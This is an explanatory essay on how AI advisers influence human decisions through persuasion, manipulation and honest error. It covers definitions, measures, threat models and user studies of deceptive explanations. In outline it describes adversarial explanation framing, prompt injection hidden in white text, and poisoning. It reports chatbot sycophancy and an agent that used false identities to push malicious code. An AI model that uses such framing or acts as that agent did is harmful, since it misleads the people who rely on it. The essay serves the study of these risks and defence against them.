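# Persuasion by AI systems as a channel for influencing human decisions

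## What counts as persuasion, manipulation and honest error

An AI system persuades people when its text or speech changes what they believe or choose. Most research on AI persuasion concerns large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text and write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They answer in fluent, confident prose and give reasons, and people consult them about savings, symptoms, elections and their own work. Much of this influence is welcome, and many people seek out a coach or an app to talk them into exercising. The concern is influence that people would not welcome. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for treating AI persuasion as a new kind of risk: a chatbot can adjust its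 approach after every reply, a long conversation can move someone in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews the vast quantity of text that passes between chatbots and their users.

Suppose a woman asks an AI adviser which of two funds to invest her savings in. Both hold the same shares, but one charges 0.1% a year and the other 0.9%. The adviser recommends the more expensive one in three confident paragraphs about her long investment horizon, the fund's diversification and the record of the firm that runs it.

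The client could read much the same text, and pay the same extra 0.8% a year, for three different reasons. The adviser may have mixed up the two fees by mistake. The company that operates the adviser may earn a commission on the more expensive fund and have written an instruction, which the client never sees, to promote it. Or the adviser may have mixed up the fees, and an intruder in the software between the model and the screen may have rewritten its reasons so that she would go on trusting the wrong answer. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) calls this last tactic an adversarial explanation attack and describes a financial assistant vulnerable to it.

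*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar puzzle, in which a chatbot tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The chatbot may have lacked the facts and produced a plausible sentence. It may have had mixed evidence but agreed with a user who already seemed convinced, because its training had rewarded agreement. Or it may have been pursuing some objective that the false belief served, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is the same in all three cases, so reading it can't show which explanation is right. The paper bases the label on the best-supported explanation of why the output misleads, and finding that explanation takes other evidence. Such evidence includes whether the falsehood comes and goes as the incentive changes and whether the model's internal states carry the right answer while the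 text gives the wrong one, neither of which the client with the two funds can test.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gets the same result with two coin flips. One determines whether a statement reads "I will" or "I will not" trade on insider information, and the other determines whether the statement also promises to admit it. A quarter of the time, the statement describes a trader who hides the trade, but nothing in the mechanism selected the concealment for its effect on anyone.

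### Definitions, and who disagrees about them

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, uses "persuasion" narrowly in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) to mean changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Simon distinguishes this from manipulation, which deceives them. El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion more widely as any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, which includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) follow this wider definition in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Their measure of "persuasive efficacy" therefore covers changes in people's beliefs or behaviour by any means, manipulative or not. They separately measure how often the system uses manipulative tactics, which they call its propensity.

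The narrow sense is better for telling the fund stories apart. In this sense, persuasion changes what a person believes or chooses by giving reasons or evidence that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation does so by deceiving the person or exploiting a weakness in how they reason or feel. An honest error is an unintended wrong answer, given as confidently as a right one. It reaches the client as persuasion because she can inspect the reasons she is given, even though one of them is false. Persuasion can therefore do harm, and it can do so even without a falsehood. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of good arguments that convince someone to feed a child a nutritious meal when nobody has mentioned the child's allergy.

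Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews the attempts. Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses a person's reason, usually because it is hidden. But most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and nagging isn't hidden. Others say that manipulation is trickery that leads someone into a faulty belief, emotion or reason. That covers Iago and the fund seller, but not nagging. A third account, that manipulation is pressure short of coercion, covers nagging but not Iago. In 2025 Shlomo Cohen gave up on necessary and sufficient conditions and argued that cases only resemble the clear examples to varying degrees. The two-part definition above is close to one that Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 (deception, or playing on a supposed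 weakness). Like his, it doesn't explain what its two parts have in common, but that defect seems tolerable for sorting experiments on chatbots.

Philosophers disagree about whether deception must be intentional. *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Steffi, who wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul, who believes her. Some philosophers hold that she deceived him. Many others hold that deceiving, like lying, is intentional, and that Steffi only misled him. Their traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson loosens the last condition, requiring only that the deceiver does not believe the claim to be true. His definition includes a man who has no view on whether a bridge is safe but convinces somebody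 that it is, when it isn't.

AI researchers also disagree about whether deception requires intent. Intent is harder to judge in their field because, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, there is no agreed way to establish what an AI system intends. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception by its effect, as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. Under that definition, even an invented citation is deception, of a kind they call behavioural. *AI Deception* (2025) treats an invented citation as an error rather than a strategy. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to induce a belief that the model itself considers false. Shkolnikov also requires intent, but allows the objective to come from outside the system.

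The definition of deception should require intent, because otherwise honest error would count as deception and the client's three misfortunes could not be told apart. Applying this definition to her case doesn't require a theory of machine minds, since the intent belongs to people, the operator in one version and the intruder in another. Shkolnikov compares a model in this position to someone who reads out a misleading script. The listener may well end up with a false belief, but the strategy came from the script.

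Deception does not need a false statement, either. The adviser could describe the fund's fees and record accurately but omit the fee for steering clients to it. The client would then falsely believe, as the operator intended, that the adviser chose the fund on its merits. That is manipulation, even though everything in the text is true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a palter. If the client had known about the steering and accepted it, Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound research on exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

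Some cases are hard to classify because no person meant to mislead, but training rewarded misleading answers. Developers often train chatbots on human ratings of their answers. If people rate an authoritative tone highly even when the answer is wrong, training will produce more of it. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may be one reason LLMs often sound confident when they are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to decide whether such cases count as manipulation. They include dropping the requirement of intent, keeping it and concluding that the machine does not manipulate, and asking whether the designer took enough care to avoid manipulative methods. The last test looks the most workable, because outsiders can examine what a developer tested for, but it has the odd result that the same text can be manipulative or not depending on how careful the designer was.

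### Why wording matters when the reader cannot check

The client could look up the fee in five minutes. She probably can't judge whether the firm's record shows skill or luck, so she has to rely on something else for that.

The Elaboration Likelihood Model, developed by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in the 1980s, describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. On the central route the person weighs the arguments, and on the peripheral route they rely on cues such as a confident tone, signs of expertise or the number of points made. People weigh the arguments more when they are motivated and able to, for example when they have a lot at stake and know enough to judge. They rely more on cues when they are tired, hurried or unfamiliar with the subject. Fan and colleagues apply the model to explanations from AI systems, where the cues include confidence, empathy and an air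 of authority.

Relying on cues can be reasonable. When a person gives a fluent, well-organised answer on pensions, the fluency is some evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to produce without any. Fluency is much weaker evidence with an LLM, which writes fluently whether its answer is right or wrong. Statistics and citations are harder to classify. They look like material for the central route, but a reader who checks none of them and is simply impressed by the quantity has taken the peripheral one. This also strains the definition of persuasion, since people do not always inspect the reasons they could inspect. El-Sayed and colleagues do not count an argument as rational persuasion if its technical language is unintelligible to the listener, but many arguments fall between that case and a table of fees.

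Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own observation and thinking. It has more to do with the source of the output than with its style. Psychologists who studied pilots using cockpit aids in the 1990s distinguished errors of commission, where people follow a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

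Reliance means acting on an AI system's advice, and overreliance means acting on it when it is wrong. Trust is an attitude and doesn't always match behavior. For example, someone short of time may follow an adviser they doubt. Calibrated trust is high when the advice is right and low when it is wrong. If an adviser is right nine times in ten, a client who always believes it will usually do well, but her trust is not calibrated because it stays high when the advice is wrong. To calibrate it, she needs a signal that varies with correctness, and the obvious candidate is how sure the adviser sounds.

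That would work if the wording followed the system's actual confidence. Shkolnikov explains that at each step the model computes probabilities for the possible next tokens, and a separate rule then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the model gives 55% to the cheap fund's name and 45% to the expensive one's. The text will show one name and no sign of how close the scores were. With a random draw, the expensive fund is named in 45% of cases even though the cheap one scored higher, and because every token becomes part of the input for the next, the following sentences may defend that choice. (The scores are themselves only a rough guide to truth, because a model can give 99% to something false.) The reader sees only the confidence that the prose conveys, which can differ from the confidence in the scores. Shi and colleagues note that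 the prose can mislead through false certainty or through hedges that understate the doubt.

Explanations have a similar weakness, because the reasons a system gives for its answer need not reflect how the answer came about. Shkolnikov's guessing game offers an analogy. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Some turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. Even if every step before that last question is identical from game to game and only the final reply involves randomness, the answers can vary. If they do, the model had not chosen 7 before the user asked.

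### The measures

To measure changes in opinion, researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with the AI system. Answers drift a little anyway, so a control group answers the same questions without talking to the system. If the people who talked to it move from 40 to 52 on average and the control group moves from 40 to 43, the effect is 12 − 3 = 9 points. That average could come from everybody moving slightly or a few people moving a lot. The effect also depends on what the control group did. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group reads information cards that favor one side, so the effect is what the conversation adds to one-sided reading.

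The switching rate is the share of people who change their answer to the AI system's after seeing that it differs from their own. The rate depends on whether the denominator includes people who already agreed with the system. If 60 people out of 100 agreed from the start and 10 of the other 40 switch, the rate is 25% of those who could switch and 10% of everybody. A trust rating is a person's own report of their attitude, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5, so a high rating does not prove that the person relies on the system.

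For choices, studies often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. Suppose 20% of people choose the worse of two options when nobody steers them, and a steering adviser raises the odds fivefold:

- odds without steering: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- odds with steering: 5 × 0.25 = 1.25
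- share with steering: 1.25 / (1 + 1.25) ≈ 0.56

An odds ratio of 5 raises the share of people choosing the worse option from 20% to about 56%, a rise of 36 percentage points. The odds are five times as high, but only 2.8 times as many people choose that option. The same odds ratio raises a starting share of 2% to about 9%, a rise of 7 points, and a starting share of 60% to about 88%, a rise of 28. Without the starting share, readers can tell little from an odds ratio about how many people changed their choice.

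All of these figures come from samples, and a confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Researchers calculate a 95% interval with a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If 20 people out of 100 choose the worse option, the interval runs from roughly 12% to 28%. If 200 out of 1,000 do, it narrows to about 17.5% to 22.5%. When the interval for a shift includes 0, or the interval for an odds ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

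## How influence through the user compares with attacks on code, models and authentication

An attacker can move the client's savings into the expensive fund without persuading her if the broker's website has a software flaw, meaning that the program accepts a request its developers never meant it to accept. For example, if the website lets any customer edit any order by changing the order number in the address bar, an attacker can open an account and rewrite the client's order.

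An attacker who has stolen a user's password can log in and place an order in the user's name. This defeats authentication, the check that a user is who they claim to be, which usually relies on a password, a phone or a fingerprint.

A third option is to attack the model that advises her. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies such attacks. According to the OECD's summary, it covers evasion, poisoning and prompt injection, among others. An evasion attack alters an input, often only slightly, so that the model misreads it. Poisoning plants bad examples in the model's training data. Prompt injection gets the model to treat text as a command, whether the text is typed in directly or hidden in something the model will read. For example, a fund's online brochure could contain an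 instruction for AI systems to recommend the fund, written in white letters on a white page.

The last route is to give the client reasons to buy the expensive fund, so that she places the order herself.

Attacks on models overlap with influence through the user. A hidden line in a brochure changes what an AI adviser recommends, but the client's savings don't move until the client accepts the recommendation. An attack on a model does damage directly only where software acts on the model's output without asking anyone, as when a spam filter lets a message through. In other cases, the attack also has to influence a person's decision.

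| | Software flaw | Attack on the model | Defeated authentication | Influence on the authorised person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker must control** | An input that reaches the faulty code | Text, images or training data that the model takes in | The user's password, device or open session | Some of what the user reads (nothing at all if the advice is wrong by accident) |
| **What changes in the system** | The program does something its developers did not intend | The model's answers, for one input or, after poisoning, until someone replaces the model | Who is using the account | Often nothing except the order that the user places |
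| **What trace is left** | Odd requests, crashes, altered files | The malicious text or data, if anyone kept it | A log-in from an unfamiliar device or place | A valid order and perhaps a saved conversation |
| **How defenders detect it** | Code review, scanning, monitoring | Tests on cases with known answers, filters on inputs | Log-in alerts, or a user who disowns an order | Comparing decisions with the right answers, often much later |
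| **How defenders repair it** | Fix the code and restore the data | Remove the planted text, or retrain the model | Reset the password and close open sessions | Correct the advice, tell the user and reverse the decision if that is still possible |

The largest difference is in detection. Investigators can recognise an altered file or a log-in from another country without judging which fund is better. But to recognise that someone has talked the client into a bad purchase, they need to know that the purchase was bad. That is easy when two funds hold the same shares and charge different fees. It is much harder when the question is whether to sell a house this year, because there may be no agreed answer until long afterwards, if ever.

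Repair is also less complete when the influence runs through the user. A developer can fix a software flaw for every customer at once, but correcting an AI system that gives bad advice protects only the people who ask it later. Those who have already asked still believe what they read, and some will have repeated it to others.

### Why access controls let the order through

Access controls check who is placing an order and whether that person is allowed to place it. The client passes both checks because she logs in with her own password, confirms the order on her own phone and spends her own money within her limit. If the broker calls to ask whether she placed the order, she says yes, whereas the same call after a password theft would have exposed the fraud at once.

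Stricter settings would not solve this. To block only her bad orders, the broker would need to know which orders are bad, and a broker that knew this would build it into the adviser. Blocking all her orders would stop her investing. A limit on the size of an order caps the loss, and a second approver may catch some mistakes, but not many if they rely on the same three confident paragraphs.

In some workplaces, a person acts as the access control. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, often stop before a risky step and ask a human to approve it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists "human-agent trust exploitation" among the ten main risks from such agents. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of security risks.) It reports that confident, polished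 explanations have misled operators into approving harmful actions. Once the operator clicks "approve", the agent proceeds with valid permission, and the log records human approval. The approval step may then itself cause harm, because anyone who reads the log later will assume that a person checked the action.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that the risks on their list are not theoretical. Their announcement names a specific incident or exploit for six of the ten, including a case of poisoned memory in Google's Gemini, but none for human-agent trust exploitation. That may only be because such exploitation leaves little evidence behind. Still, the announcement provides much stronger evidence of hijacked agents than of misled operators.

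### The threat model of Fan, Zhang and Yuan

A threat model is a security engineer's statement of what an attacker wants, what they can touch and what they can't. Fan and colleagues wrote one for attacks on the explanations that AI advisers give. They start from a chain of four steps:

x → AI model → (ŷ, e) → H → y_h

1. The input x goes into the model. In the client's case it is her question and the details of the two funds.
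2. The model returns an answer ŷ (here, the name of a fund) together with an explanation e.
3. The human H reads both. The explanation is how she judges the model's reasoning and its confidence.
4. She makes the decision y_h, which may or may not match ŷ.

The attacker wants the user to accept the model's prediction ŷ when it is wrong. In Fan and colleagues' setup, the attacker can change only the explanation, not the input x, the prediction ŷ or the options shown to the user. The explanation has to stay grammatical and suit the context, since gibberish would give the attack away.

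Within those limits the attacker picks a framing strategy s, which combines a type of reasoning (such as an analogy or a step-by-step account), a type of evidence (such as citations and statistics, or an equation), a tone and a visual presentation. Fan and colleagues define seven types of reasoning, three of evidence, three tones and two presentations, which gives 126 combinations. An attacker defending the expensive fund might compare it to a well-filled basket, cite a finance journal, sympathise with the client about how overwhelming investing can be and add a chart.

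To measure how well a strategy works, they define the trust miscalibration gap:

ΔT(q, s) = E_u[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))] − E_u[T(u, q, e_B(q))]

Here q is a task, such as the choice between the funds, and u is a user. T is the user's reported trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, meaning how willing they are to rely on the answer given the explanation. The explanation e_A(q, s) uses the attacker's framing, e_B(q) is a benign explanation without it, and E_u is the average over users. If users report an average trust of 4.8 with the framed explanation and 3.5 with the benign one, the gap is 1.3 points. The attacker looks for the strategy with the largest gap on tasks where the model's answer is wrong.

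The formula holds the task fixed and varies only the explanation. But Fan and colleagues also describe the gap as the difference in trust between correct and incorrect outputs, and their experiment measures this difference instead. In the benign trials, people see a right answer with a valid explanation, and in the adversarial trials, they see a wrong answer with an explanation built on the same template.

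The two versions of the gap can give opposite impressions of the same attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that users report a trust of 5.0 in a right answer, 3.5 in a wrong answer with a plain explanation and 4.8 in the same wrong answer with a persuasive one. The formula gives a gap of 4.8 − 3.5 = 1.3, a large success for the attacker. The experiment's comparison gives 4.8 − 5.0 = −0.2, which looks like a small failure even though users now trust a wrong answer almost as much as a right one. A gap near zero is therefore already a bad result in the experiment's version. That version shows whether people's trust is calibrated, but only the formula's version isolates the effect of the framing, and it requires a group that sees wrong answers with plain explanations.

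Neither version reaches the last step of the chain, since T is a report of trust and y_h is a decision.

### The attacker still has to get in

The claim that an attacker can leave the model's answer unchanged is more defensible than the claim by Fan and colleagues, in February 2026, that the attacker "does not need to alter data, models, or code". Several of the methods they list involve such changes. The attacker can write prompts that draw persuasive but misleading explanations out of the model, but can also alter the model through malicious fine-tuning (training it further on chosen examples) or poison its data. A third option is to take over the middleware, the software that carries text from the model to the screen. Rewriting text in transit usually means breaking into somebody's code or server.

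In one scenario, a tool advises doctors, and a central configuration sets its prompt templates and style of explanation for all of them. An attacker might steal an administrator's password and change the template so that every explanation cites statistics in a neutral tone, while leaving the diagnoses alone. The attack defeats authentication first, then alters the model's instructions, and through them influences doctors' judgment. Ordinary security can stop it at the first step. Strong administrator passwords and a record of every template change would protect the doctors, though neither measure deals with persuasion itself.

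An intruder with that much access might still leave the answers untouched because they are easier to check than the paragraph underneath. A hospital can compare the tool's diagnoses with confirmed ones every month and raise an alarm when accuracy falls, but few hospitals would have a comparable test for the paragraph. An attacker can therefore change the paragraph without affecting the measured accuracy. This only helps an attacker who is content with the model's existing mistakes, though, and someone who wants a particular patient to get a particular drug will need to change the answer too.

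The company that runs the adviser writes its instructions, so it can influence the client without breaking in. Honest mistakes by the adviser don't require a break-in either. A security team that stops every break-in will therefore still miss two of the three ways the client can get bad advice.

### What an attacker adds to honest error

The following figures are an illustration and do not come from any study. Suppose that people make 10,000 decisions with an AI adviser, that 5% of the advice is wrong and that people follow 60% of the wrong advice:

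- wrong advice: 10,000 × 0.05 = 500
- wrong advice that people follow: 500 × 0.60 = 300

The 300 wrong decisions are the same whether the adviser made its 500 errors by accident or somebody chose them. (Some of the 300 people might have decided wrongly without any advice, so the adviser did not necessarily cause all of them.)

An attacker can choose which decisions go wrong. Suppose the decisions are about payments, of which 9,900 are for $100 and 100 are for $10,000, and each wrong decision loses the whole sum. If 500 accidental errors are spread evenly, they affect 5 of the large payments and 495 of the small ones. An attacker who can cause 500 errors would target all 100 large payments.

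- accidental errors: 3 large and 297 small losses, or $30,000 + $29,700 = $59,700
- chosen errors: 60 large and 240 small losses, or $600,000 + $24,000 = $624,000

In both cases the adviser is wrong 5% of the time and people make 300 wrong decisions, but the losses are more than ten times as large in the attacker's case. An attacker could also leave the accidental errors alone and add wrong advice on the 95 large payments that the adviser had right. The error rate would rise only from 5% to 5.95%, which is easy to overlook in a monthly report, and the losses would rise to $629,700.

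An attacker who chooses the cases can also make every error favour the same fund, whereas accidental errors may favour different funds at different times. The attacker can choose questions that users find hard to check, which would probably raise the 60%.

However, an unlucky pattern of accidental errors could cost as much as an attack. The errors may cluster in unusual cases, which may also be the expensive ones. And when thousands of people consult the same model, a single error about pensions can reach all of them.

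The attacker in Fan and colleagues' threat model has less power than the one in this illustration, because that attacker can only make people more likely to follow advice and cannot make the advice wrong. If better framing raises the share of wrong answers that people follow from 60% to 70%, wrong decisions rise from 300 to 350. But the attacker has to know which 500 answers are wrong. An attacker who does not know, and who frames all 10,000 explanations persuasively, will also make people follow more of the 9,500 right answers. If that rate also rises from 60% to 70%, another 950 people take good advice and another 50 take bad advice, so the attack would probably help its victims on balance. The threat is therefore more serious when the attacker knows the subject better than the adviser does, or controls the answer as well as the explanation.

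### Is this just social engineering?

Security professionals use the term social engineering for getting authorised people to do harmful things, through phishing emails, fake invoices or calls from someone claiming to be from the IT department, for example. A sceptic could say that influence through an AI adviser is the same technique with better writing and needs no category of its own. NHIMG's industry glossary does use a separate term, human-agent trust exploitation, but places it partly under social engineering. It describes this as a persuasion-driven attack on the human decision-maker, distinct from prompt injection.

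One reply is that the user already trusts the source. Staff trained against social engineering learn to check who sent a message and to be wary of strangers in a hurry. The client's AI adviser passes those checks because she opened it herself and asked it a question, and it may have given her good answers for months. Someone who tampers with the adviser therefore doesn't have to earn her trust, as a con artist would.

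This is a difference of degree. When criminals break into a finance director's mailbox and send payment instructions from the real address, people generally call it social engineering. The intruder who rewrites the adviser's explanations is doing something very similar, so the sceptic is mostly right about deliberate attacks.

The better reply is that the harm doesn't need an attacker. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* names hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible but invented content, as a major cause of credible-looking false output. If the adviser has mixed up the two fees, there is no impostor for the client to spot or criminal for the police to trace. A company that treats the whole subject as social engineering will teach its staff to recognise impostors, which won't help anyone whose adviser is genuine but wrong. The sceptic can answer that a mistake without an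 attacker is a matter of product quality, not security. That seems fair as a point about terminology, but the client is just as badly off, and the company still has to decide who is responsible for preventing such mistakes.

AI systems can also carry out conventional social engineering against strangers. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that an agent in a deliberately permissive cybersecurity test had used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and that the maintainer refused.

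### Where security classifications put overreliance and misinformation

NIST's classification sorts attacks partly by what the attacker wants. Vassilev, its first author, lists four goals in a set of slides: making a model unavailable, causing incorrect output, learning private information about its data or parameters, and bypassing its owner's restrictions on its use. All four are things that happen to the AI system. The entry points that Fan and colleagues describe fit well, since prompt injection and poisoning are both NIST categories. The attack on the explanation itself fits less neatly. It could count as incorrect output, since the explanation is output too, but the answer is no more wrong than before, and the harm is in what the reader concludes from the explanation. An honest error has no attacker, so it doesn't fit a classification by attackers' goals.

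OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models once had an entry called "Overreliance". Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that the 2025 edition turned this entry into "Misinformation" and put the emphasis on hallucinations that mislead users. The new name shifts attention from the user's reliance to the model's unintentional errors. This makes the entry more useful to developers, who can work on the model's output directly, but harm still requires both a false answer and a user who acts on it.

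Overreliance came back in the separate list for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises human-agent trust exploitation as someone using people's over-trust to manipulate them. Other entries match the remaining routes in the table above. "Unexpected code execution" concerns software, "memory and context poisoning" concerns what the model takes in, and "identity and privilege abuse" concerns agents that reuse or leak credentials. Together, OWASP's two lists cover both the accidental and the deliberate version of the client's story, but under different names.

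The 2026 edition of OWASP's language-model list appeared in August. It ranks prompt injection first and misinformation seventh, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Misinformation was ninth in the previous edition. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by a security vendor, separates a vote from the incident data behind the ranking and reports that the incident data placed misinformation far higher. By contrast, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row even though relatively few incidents were recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

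Security specialists may worry more about harm that someone causes deliberately. They could be right to, since one successful injection into an agent with wide permissions might do more damage than many wrong answers, and a count of incidents ignores severity. The count is also biased toward errors such as invented court citations, which are easy to notice and report, while a successful injection may go unnoticed.

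OWASP (2026) also links the new edition to other frameworks, including NIST's work, MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems) and CWE (a list of types of software and hardware weakness). These links help security teams find related material. But a mixed-up fee is still neither a coding flaw nor an attacker's technique, so a team that works only from catalogues of attacks could easily overlook it.

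Statistics on security breaches are not much help in judging how common influence through the user is. When analysts report the share of breaches that involve a "human element", they typically count stolen passwords, phishing and employees' mistakes together, so the figure is a poor measure of the influence of AI advice. They also count only breaches, in which someone accesses data or systems without permission. If a client buys an expensive fund because her adviser recommended it, her loss will not appear in the figures.

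## Explanations and confidence tested on questions with a known answer

The client's broker cannot tell her bad orders from her good ones, and a researcher following her real investments often couldn't either. Experimenters avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, drawn from sources such as exams, film trivia or old school records. They then know whether each piece of advice was right and can measure overreliance directly. However, participants rarely care much about the answers and lose little by being wrong.

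### Do people trust wrong answers as much as right ones?

Fan and colleagues tested their threat model on 205 adults recruited at a US university and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style test for language models, along with an AI system's answer and an explanation of it. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7, then said whether they based the rating on the explanation, their own knowledge or their attitude to AI in general.

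The language model Llama 3.3 wrote each explanation in an assigned framing. Smaller models then checked the framing and scored how convincing the text was, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring explanations. The results therefore apply to fairly convincing explanations of wrong answers, which are probably what an attacker would use.

One sample question is what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI system answers "upward movement of the epiglottis". Its explanation compares the epiglottis to a smart lid over the airway and cites a well-known physiology textbook. The epiglottis actually folds down, as a lid would. A reader who pictured the lid could catch the mistake, but one who saw the textbook citation may not check.

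Participants named the explanation as their reason on about 65% of trials, whether the answer was right or wrong. On those trials, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with no difference. When participants relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

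Across all of the roughly 7,500 ratings in the study by Fan and colleagues, trust averaged about 4.4 for wrong answers and 4.8 for right ones, a gap of 0.37 points. Fan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that people trust adversarial and benign explanations almost equally. That holds for the trials where people said they had relied on the explanation, and for the much smaller number where they said they had relied on their attitude to AI (4.03 for wrong answers and 3.98 for right ones).

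The choice of subgroup matters because people gave their reason after seeing the answer. A participant who knows that an answer is wrong will probably rate it low and say that she relied on her own knowledge. Her rating is then excluded from the explanation group, which leaves a larger share of people who could not tell whether the answer was right. Unsurprisingly, such people trust right and wrong answers equally. It is more worrying that the explanation group accounts for about two-thirds of the trials and that its trust in wrong answers was above the midpoint of the scale.

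The trust ratings have two other weaknesses. On the sample survey page, people rate how much they trust the explanation, not the answer. The study also can't show how much trust the explanations added, because every answer came with one, even if the plainest framing said little more than that the model predicted a certain option.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
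|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Fan and colleagues suggest that persuasive explanations work best in "fact-driven" subjects, where an explanation can sound authoritative. But history is also full of facts, and it shows the largest gap in the other direction. A simpler account is that the participants knew more history than physiology. The results by difficulty fit this account. On easy questions, trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, while on hard questions it was slightly higher for wrong answers (4.73) than for right ones (4.53). Exam writers may have contributed to that reversal by choosing wrong options that tempt people who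 half know the subject.

Among the framings, citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone did better than flattery or sympathy in most subjects. In the two most successful combinations, which used citations and statistics with a neutral tone, wrong answers received 0.91 and 0.86 points more trust than right ones.

The ranking of individual combinations is unreliable, though. If the ratings were spread evenly over the 126 combinations, each would have about 60, only 15 of them for right answers. With ratings this scattered, chance would typically move a combination's gap by about half a point, so the best of the 126 would look impressive even if they all worked equally well. The averages for citations and for neutral tone are more reliable because they draw on far more ratings.

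Fan and colleagues also count people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable. These people rated wrong answers relatively high, at 4.61 on average, but rated right answers 5.78. They trusted all answers more, yet distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than most other participants did. Participants aged 18 to 24 barely distinguished them, with a gap of 0.14 points. Which group is more at risk depends on whether risk is judged by how much people trust the answers or by how well their trust matches the answers' correctness.

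### What the explanation adds to a wrong answer

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need to show some people the wrong answer without one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with 589 people in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each participant rated 20 true or false news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), read AI feedback and could then change the rating. About half saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the others saw a label followed by reasons. In both groups, roughly half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

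Wrong labels with explanations raised belief in false headlines more, and lowered belief in true ones more, than wrong labels alone. So the explanation adds to the influence of a wrong answer, at least for headlines that most people can't check from memory.

One false headline said that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh, while the accurate one said only that the organisation had announced nothing of the kind. The deceptive explanation gave readers a scene to imagine. Anyone denying that something happened is at a disadvantage because they have no such scene to describe.

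Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. This may partly reflect how far people's ratings could move. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an accurate explanation, but can go down by three after a deceptive one. If people's first guesses tend to be right, wrong feedback contradicts them more often and so has more room to change their ratings. The comparison between explanations and bare labels doesn't have this problem, because both groups received equally wrong labels.

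Explanations were somewhat less convincing when their reasons did not support the conclusion. One explanation, for example, defended a headline about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand. It said that the channel supports Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager, but both claims could be true whether or not the channel planned to expand. Neither a high score on a test of reflective thinking nor low trust in AI necessarily protected people.

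GPT-3, a much older model than those behind today's chatbots, wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept only the better ones. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), covered 1,192 people and included trivia as well as headlines. In one sample item, the statement "The black box in a plane is black" is marked true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange is labeled deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the "deceptive" explanation was right. The published version reports only on the people who judged headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect it, but the earlier version's trivia results need more caution.

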